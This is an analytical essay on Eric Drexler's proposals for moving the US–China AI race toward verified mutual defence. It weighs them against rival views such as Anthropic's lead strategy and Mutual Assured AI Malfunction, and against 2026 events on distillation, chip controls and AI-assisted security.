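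A state that isn't sure of winning is taking a terrible risk, but being sure would be dangerous too. If one side were clearly about to win, the other might see that as a threat to its existence and strike first. Drexler describes a nuclear explosion high above the sea off an enemy's coast. Its electromagnetic pulse could destroy unprotected data centres for hundreds of kilometres without directly injuring anyone, and the attacker might gamble that the enemy would respond in kind rather than launch a nuclear strike on its cities.

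This shows why racing is dangerous, but danger alone does not make states cooperate. A state that expects its rival to race may still prefer the uncertainties of competing to the near certainty of being dominated. Uncertainty can also cause conflict. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Drexler also wants more transparency, but as a way for states to stop racing.

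James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AI would let anyone win in the sense that Drexler fears. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, without having tested the plan under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys and move its forces unpredictably. Even a state far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, victory is worth less than +100 and defeat is less bad than -100, which weakens the case for both racing and striking first. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

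### What the distillation dispute shows

The dispute over distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) is a useful test of whether a lead can be secure. In a joint advisory, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from these models. Much of the traffic allegedly passed through resellers known as "transfer stations", which helped the companies get around regional restrictions. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development and cuts its cost.

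China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, cites a US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

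Either account supports Drexler's claim that a lead is hard to keep. If the US official is right, a company that sells access to its best model also gives its rivals output they can train on. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and by September the agencies had reported that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3. If the two other sources are right, Chinese developers are good enough to keep closing the gap even if American companies stop the copying.

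The case is weaker evidence that the United States could lose its lead. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who used the technique themselves, warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Washington may reasonably doubt that it can stay far ahead and still not expect to fall behind.

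Drexler's list of uncertainties includes whether leaders can trust their own intelligence agencies, and the advisory gives some reason for doubt. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek was distilling Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025. The error suggests that officials should be careful about estimating the gap between American and Chinese AI from such reports, though it doesn't refute the main accusation. Other estimates of the gap also differ. Ferguson wrote in June 2026 that China's AI industry was approaching parity, while Anthropic had said a month earlier that American models were at least several months ahead.

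### Building a lead first

Anthropic, one of the companies that hold that lead, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Drexler's. Its paper *2028* (2026) argues that a race is dangerous when it is close. With a rival just behind, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. A government that used AI mainly for repression could also carry out far more of it if it no longer needed large numbers of people to do so. Anthropic therefore wants democracies to lead by a wide margin, and thinks that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It supports talks with China on AI safety and expects them to go best when the US is far ahead.

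The plan depends on computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It argues that better algorithms cannot make up for this, because finding them also takes a lot of computing power. A company with more chips can run more experiments, and the better models that result can help to build their successors. Drexler thinks new methods keep undermining predictions based on chips. Chinese progress so far fits parts of both views, since Chinese companies have stayed close with far fewer chips but still describe the shortage as a serious constraint.

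Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, disputes several assumptions behind Anthropic's plan in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Anthropic expects armed forces to start using new AI capabilities within weeks. Ding replies that electricity took decades to change how armies worked, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes even ten years, a lead of one or two years matters much less. He also doubts that a large American lead would necessarily be safer, and warns that tighter chip controls would make cooperation harder. Chips might later be useful for verification, but China would have little reason to trust American chips after years of being denied them. A reader of Ding's newsletter objected that he hardly considers very rapid AI progress, the case in which Anthropic's plan would matter most.

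Drexler's objection is strongest in that same case. If AI is improving AI quickly, a two-year lead could become decisive, and China would have a reason to act before that happened. Anthropic says the competition has no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. If so, a pre-emptive strike would be less tempting, but the lead would also be less valuable. A lead could still help bring about Drexler's outcome if the leader used it to offer a fair division and accepted checks on itself. Anthropic hopes for good terms for democracies, and China would need some reason to believe it would get good terms too.

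### Threatening to sabotage the winner

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree with Drexler that a bid for dominance would provoke an attack, and they want to use that threat to keep the peace. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. A state that tries to build AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals must expect them to disable the project first. The rivals could start with spying and covert tampering, such as corrupting training data, then openly launch cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb data centres.

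This plan has the great advantage of needing neither trust nor a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think the situation already exists, because sabotage is much easier than protection. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. A rival also has reason to stop a reckless project, since it would suffer whether the builders succeeded or lost control of their AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each level of sabotage means, put data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial facility by mistake. In effect, the plan would remove the top payoff from Drexler's matrix, because nobody can expect +100 from a bid for domination that rivals will always wreck.

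In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler objects to deterrence in general. He argues that under such deep uncertainty, a state seeking peace through strength will act like one seeking superiority. It cannot tell how much strength is enough, so it keeps building, and its rival cannot tell where it means to stop. This is the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. Threatening sabotage should require less strength than threatening a whole country, but Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects. A state that can disable all of a rival's data centres has taken a large step towards dominating it.

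Deterrence of this kind could also fail catastrophically. To enforce it, a state has to recognize a dangerous project before it succeeds and disable it without starting a war. If AI improves through thousands of small steps spread over many companies, as Drexler expects, it is hard to say when a project becomes dangerous. A state could attack a rival over an ordinary upgrade, or wait until it is too late to stop the project. The authors accept much of this risk. They do not intend the stand-off to last for decades, and they expect the danger of sabotage to give states a reason to adopt verification.

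The two plans differ most sharply over defence. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's AI projects to stay vulnerable, and compare this with the 1972 treaty in which the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. Drexler wants both sides to become very hard to attack. Moving from their arrangement to his would be dangerous unless both sides built up their defences together, because a state that protected its data centres first could pursue dominance without fear of sabotage.

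### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have competed and cooperated at the same time. Less than three weeks after the distillation advisory, they agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Days later the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

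These agreements resemble the easy early steps that Drexler recommends, and the Shenzhen pledge addresses the fear that a rival will take people out of military decisions to act faster. But they commit the two governments to little. A pledge about human involvement is hard to check from outside, and Bessent said in the same interview that American labs needed to keep their technological lead. Neither government has agreed to let the other inspect its most advanced AI work, and in Drexler's matrix, cooperation is worth choosing because a state that cheats may be caught.

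## What does Drexler want done now, and could it work?

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (December 2024), Drexler proposes preparing now for a later change of policy. States would go on competing for now while analysts work out how rivals could move to coordinated defence, so that leaders have a plan ready when the race begins to frighten them. He does not ask Washington or Beijing to open their laboratories to inspectors today, because he thinks a call to reverse current policy would be unrealistic.

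This depends on large institutions being able to pursue one policy while studying another, as they often do. Some of a defence ministry's staff can study an alternative without its leaders having to endorse it until they want it. Drexler also expects a pivot to meet less resistance than disarmament would. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he argues that arms makers and intelligence agencies would get new work designing and building defences, and that much of what they had developed for the race would still be useful.

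Drexler wants people to prepare on three tracks at once. On the technical and institutional track, they would study how AI could help states deploy defences and verification systems quickly. On the political and cultural track, they would study how governments might come to see their national interests differently as the risks grow. On the multilateral track, people with contacts in rival countries would explain the possible shared gains to the analysts who advise leaders there.

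Drexler sketches how this could play out in four stages:

1. Studies of AI-enabled defence lead to unofficial talks between experts from rival states, and then to detailed contingency plans.
2. Mounting uncertainty forces governments to reconsider their strategy. The unofficial talks shape the official ones, and the contingency plans become policy.
3. Urgency overcomes bureaucratic habits. States start to verify one another's forces and, as their productive capacity grows, quickly shift from offence to defence.
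4. The great powers keep their autonomy and their quarrels, but those quarrels no longer threaten anyone's existence.

The second stage is the hardest to believe. Frightened leaders reach for plans that already exist, including war plans. Drexler also wants the pivot to come "late in the game, but before a crisis". Leaders can't build the defences if they try too early, and somebody may already have attacked if they wait too long. His own argument about uncertainty implies that nobody can be sure how much time is left. He thinks a change in military posture could take years or only months, and months would be very little time to negotiate inspections from scratch.

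### Checking a rival without learning its secrets

Inspections would rely on structured transparency, which reveals agreed information and keeps the rest secret. In his July 2024 essay *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler points out that Washington and Moscow have done this before. They let each other's surveillance aircraft fly over military sites, with limits on the cameras and the number of flights. They also admitted inspectors to missile factories on agreed terms and left their missile silos visible to satellites.

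Drexler thinks AI and secure software could make such arrangements much more flexible. Suppose two states agree that each may have 1,000 long-range attack drones and unlimited short-range interceptors. State B wants to check State A's factories, but A does not want B to learn how its drones navigate or where it keeps them. The table uses invented numbers to show how Drexler's tools could help.

| Tool | Use in the drone agreement |
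|---|---|
| Pattern discovery | An AI model that both states have examined searches A's factory records inside a sealed computing centre for signs of extra attack drones |
| Query filtering | B may ask how many attack drones left a factory in March, but not how they navigate |
| Rate limits | B gets 20 questions a month, so it can't assemble A's war plans from thousands of small answers |
| Redaction | The system blacks out guidance parts in any photograph it releases |
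| Time windows | B learns where A kept its drones only after 90 days, too late to use the information for targeting |
| Multi-party permission | A full inspection needs two of three digital keys, held by A, B and a neutral inspector |

The two-of-three rule means that A can't block an inspection alone and B can't order one alone.

The computing centre receives only what the sensors record, though. A could build drones in a factory it never declared, or show the cameras a false scene. Satellites could count missile silos because silos are large and don't move, whereas a drone workshop fits in a warehouse and a copy of an AI model fits on a few disks. B would still need spies and satellites to look for undeclared sites. The centre would also hold secrets A wants to keep from B, which would give B's hackers a strong reason to attack it.

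Drexler acknowledges that larger systems are more complex, have more points of attack and require more trust. He argues that rivals can start with imperfect checks and use them to build better ones. This is plausible but slow, and a late pivot would leave little time for it. The US–China agreements of 2026 have not started that process, because none provides for inspections.

### Defence by weight of numbers

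Verification would matter most if it let states defend themselves without frightening their rivals. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that whether states can do this depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state can tell a rival's offensive forces from its defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
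|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: states arm like aggressors even if they only want safety | States still alarm one another, but all may be able to feel secure |
| **Forces look different** | Aggression is possible, but others get warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought Europe before the First World War came close to the top-left case. Leaders believed that attacking first brought a great advantage, and they saw little difference between an army built to invade and one built to resist invasion. A line of forts is different because it can stop an invading army but can't be used to invade another country.

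Drexler believes AI can move the great powers from the top left to the bottom right. Verification would show which forces were defensive, and large-scale production would give defence the advantage. He does not claim that defensive technology is inherently better. In a note to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that states deploy offence and defence on roughly the same scale.

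Drones illustrate his point. Suppose it takes five interceptors to stop one attack drone, and an interceptor costs as much as an attack drone, so the technology favours attack. If A has 1,000 attack drones, B needs 5,000 interceptors. With enough factories, B could build 50,000, ten times what it needs. But A has AI too, and if it also built 50,000 attack drones, B would need 250,000 interceptors and A would regain its advantage. More production helps the defender only if something limits the number of attack drones. In Drexler's plan this is a verified limit, so the defence depends on how well the inspections work.

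Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a different approach in *d/acc* (2025). He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that spread power instead of concentrating it. People can start on that without a treaty. Drexler's approach could work even where the technology favours attack, but rivals have to agree to it first.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case. If defences stop 99% of 1,000 incoming warheads, the remaining ten could still destroy ten cities. Jervis also noted that when peace depends on each side's ability to retaliate, a shield over one side's cities threatens the other, because the shielded side could attack and survive the retaliation. States would have to build such shields at the same pace, and inspectors would have to count them as carefully as they count missiles.

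### Warnings and threats

One government may see all this before its rival does. For that situation, Drexler proposes coercive cooperation, a policy of pressure meant to help the rival overcome ignorance, habit and distrust.

Drexler takes the method from *The Strategy of Conflict*, in which the economist Thomas Schelling separated warnings from threats. "If you invade us, we will fight" is a warning, and it is believable because a country under invasion would want to fight anyway. "If you invade our ally, we will use nuclear weapons" is a threat, which the enemy may doubt because carrying it out could be ruinous. Drexler prefers warnings. Without threatening to punish anybody, a government can tell its rival that an unlimited AI race may destroy them both. It can publish the analysis behind the warning so that the rival's experts can check it and make the same case at home. Drexler advises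 against a public confrontation, which would make it harder for those experts to be heard.

The policy is less convincing if the rival refuses. Drexler argues that a state that understands mutual defence and still rejects it signals that it may be hostile, and that a military build-up against it would be a natural response rather than a punishment. But the state may have refused because it did not trust the inspections. If the state that made the offer then armed faster, the refusing state's generals would probably see this as a threat.

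### Which capability comes first?

Drexler predicts the order in which the necessary capabilities will arrive, but not the dates, and explains his reasons in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. Provably secure software comes first, because AI is already improving quickly at coding and proving theorems. Structured transparency comes next, since nobody can rely on a monitoring system that a rival can hack. Great productive capacity takes longer, because factories are harder to develop than software or sensors. New kinds of systems can spread widely only once those factories exist, and overwhelming defence comes last because it needs everything else. Faster AI progress would shorten the sequence without changing the order.

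This helps leaders somewhat in timing a pivot. If secure software is everywhere and monitoring systems work, but the factories are not ready, leaders are roughly in the middle.

The first step relies on formal methods, in which developers produce code together with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, and a small, simple program checks the proof. Drexler argues in *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* (June 2024) that this suits AI very well. The checker accepts or rejects each attempt, so a model can learn by trial and error, as AI learned to play Go, and nobody has to trust the model that wrote the code. Some of the specification is also easy to write, because every user wants a program that doesn't crash or let intruders in.

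A proof doesn't cover what the specification leaves out, and it holds only if the hardware works. For example, an attack called Rowhammer corrupts data by repeatedly accessing nearby cells in a memory chip, and no proof about the code alone can prevent this. Drexler acknowledges the problem. His eventual solution is to make chips with atomic precision at a single site, where inspectors could check the whole process. He calls this "realistic (though not yet credible)", so a near-term pivot would have to rely on ordinary chip factories and their long supply chains.

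Specialists expect the first step but don't think it has happened yet. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream after decades as "a bit of a fringe pursuit" (Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*). Galois, a formal methods company with an interest in the matter, thinks AI now makes proofs abundant, but its *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* describes verified systems as still rare, expensive and mostly isolated from one another.

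Meanwhile, the big security stories of 2026 were about finding and patching flaws. In April Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to secure their software. In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A clear advantage in finding flaws would have been more useful to defenders, who have to find a flaw to fix it but rarely need to exploit it. The selected organisations had a head start of about two months before Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

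On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, The Next Web reported. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, according to SC Media UK, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

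Defenders did well there, partly because friendly researchers looked first. But site owners still had to install the fix before attackers reached them, and they will have to do it again for the next flaw. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* therefore calls for software that is correct from the start. A version of PHP that was proven correct would remove many of these races to patch. But somebody would first have to specify what PHP should do, and old websites may depend on its quirks. Drexler would rebuild such software from the bottom up to meet users' needs, without reproducing every old bug. The 11-day rewrite of Bun shows that large rewrites can be quick with AI, but Sumner checked that one with tests, not proofs.

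Drexler's order also leaves out offence, and attackers can skip most of the steps. A cyberattack needs coding skill but no factories, and making a deadly virus needs a laboratory but no new industrial base. Dangerous attacks could therefore come near the start of the sequence, and an overwhelming defence only at the end. If each step came a year after the one before, the gap would last four years, or four months if AI cut the interval to a month.

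For that period, Drexler can offer early agreements that structured transparency makes possible. Otherwise states would still depend on deterrence, which he describes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* as fragile and liable to fail catastrophically. Restricted releases like Glasswing can provide some extra time. A bad enough attack during the gap could stop the pivot, because governments close to war are unlikely to share factory records with each other.

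### Who would control a hypercapable world?

In *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, Cotton-Barratt calls Drexler's approach "strategic judo". Drexler mostly tries to arrange matters so that governments reach a good outcome by following their own interests, rather than pushing them towards it. But Cotton-Barratt lists important questions on which Drexler says little. If only a few companies can afford the largest models, how concentrated will economic power become? How could a hypercapable world go badly wrong? At what points could the future take different paths, and what could people do to affect which one it takes?

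The first two questions are closely related. Defensive stability protects states from one another, but not people from a government that owns the factories, the AI and the sensors. A repressive government that no outsider can threaten might last a very long time. Drexler's fourth stage, in which great powers keep their autonomy, would suit such a government.

Drexler sees part of this danger. In a note to *Coercive Cooperation*, he offers what he calls a truism: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." For example, AI that monitored gene synthesis everywhere could stop someone from making a pandemic virus. He adds that intervention on this scale "immediately suggests dystopian prospects".

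His remedy is to use structured transparency at home as well. AI systems would search rich data inside a secure boundary but could report only specific threats. Human investigators could ask a limited number of narrow questions about a case, and would need substantial evidence to see more, much as they need a subpoena now. That would be far better than letting the police read everything, but it is weaker than the same arrangement between states. State B holds a key and can leave the agreement if A cheats, while a citizen has no key and the government that runs the system may be able to change its rules. Drexler wants the overseers to be overseen too, which requires courts and legislatures strong enough to insist on it.

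Drexler does not spell out what to do first, but his order of capabilities suggests starting with secure software and small trials of verification, which would be useful even if no pivot ever came. He does say that early cooperation on verification and safety standards would be a "zero-regret" option for both sides.

### Reception

Some readers found the January 2026 synthesis vague and disliked its partly AI-written prose. One reader who had taken part in the debate over the 2019 report recalled that Drexler had ignored questions like Cotton-Barratt's even when others asked him. Cotton-Barratt now tells newcomers that people have found the synthesis a difficult place to start.

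Drexler has a general explanation for why readers reject his ideas. In *When Ideas Round to False*, he argues that complex ideas lose their conditions as they spread, until the popular version is false. Critics then rightly reject that version, but dismiss the original along with it. His main example is his own work. He had proposed molecular machines that would guide chemical reactions, but popular accounts turned these into tiny robots that stacked atoms like toy bricks, and chemists objected that atoms do not behave that way. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed his actual analysis in 2006 and found that it used accepted science, but described the devices as "as-yet unrealizable".

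Drexler has a point about nanotechnology, but the argument doesn't help a reader who asks how a mechanism would work, and an author could use it to dismiss almost any critic. It also exposes a problem with the late pivot. A plan for leaders in an emergency has to still make sense when summarized on one page. This one is easily shortened to "race now, cooperate later", which omits the preparation that is supposed to make cooperation possible and gives anyone who wants to race an excuse.

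The clearest sign that others are taking up Drexler's ideas is a set of proposals from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe tools that could help people reason and coordinate. In one sketch, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor. The auditor reads all of one organisation's data and answers only the questions both have agreed on, and its servers then delete the data. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explicitly connect this to structured transparency in Drexler's sense. They also warn that tools for confidential coordination could help companies fix prices or conspirators plan a coup. Drexler hardly discusses this danger in his essays on rival states.

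Since Cotton-Barratt is the lead author, the sketches are not independent evidence that the ideas are spreading. Drexler also advises two organisations that work on AI governance and risk, which gives him a way to reach policy analysts. For the late pivot to work, defence ministry officials in at least two rival countries would also have to read his ideas.
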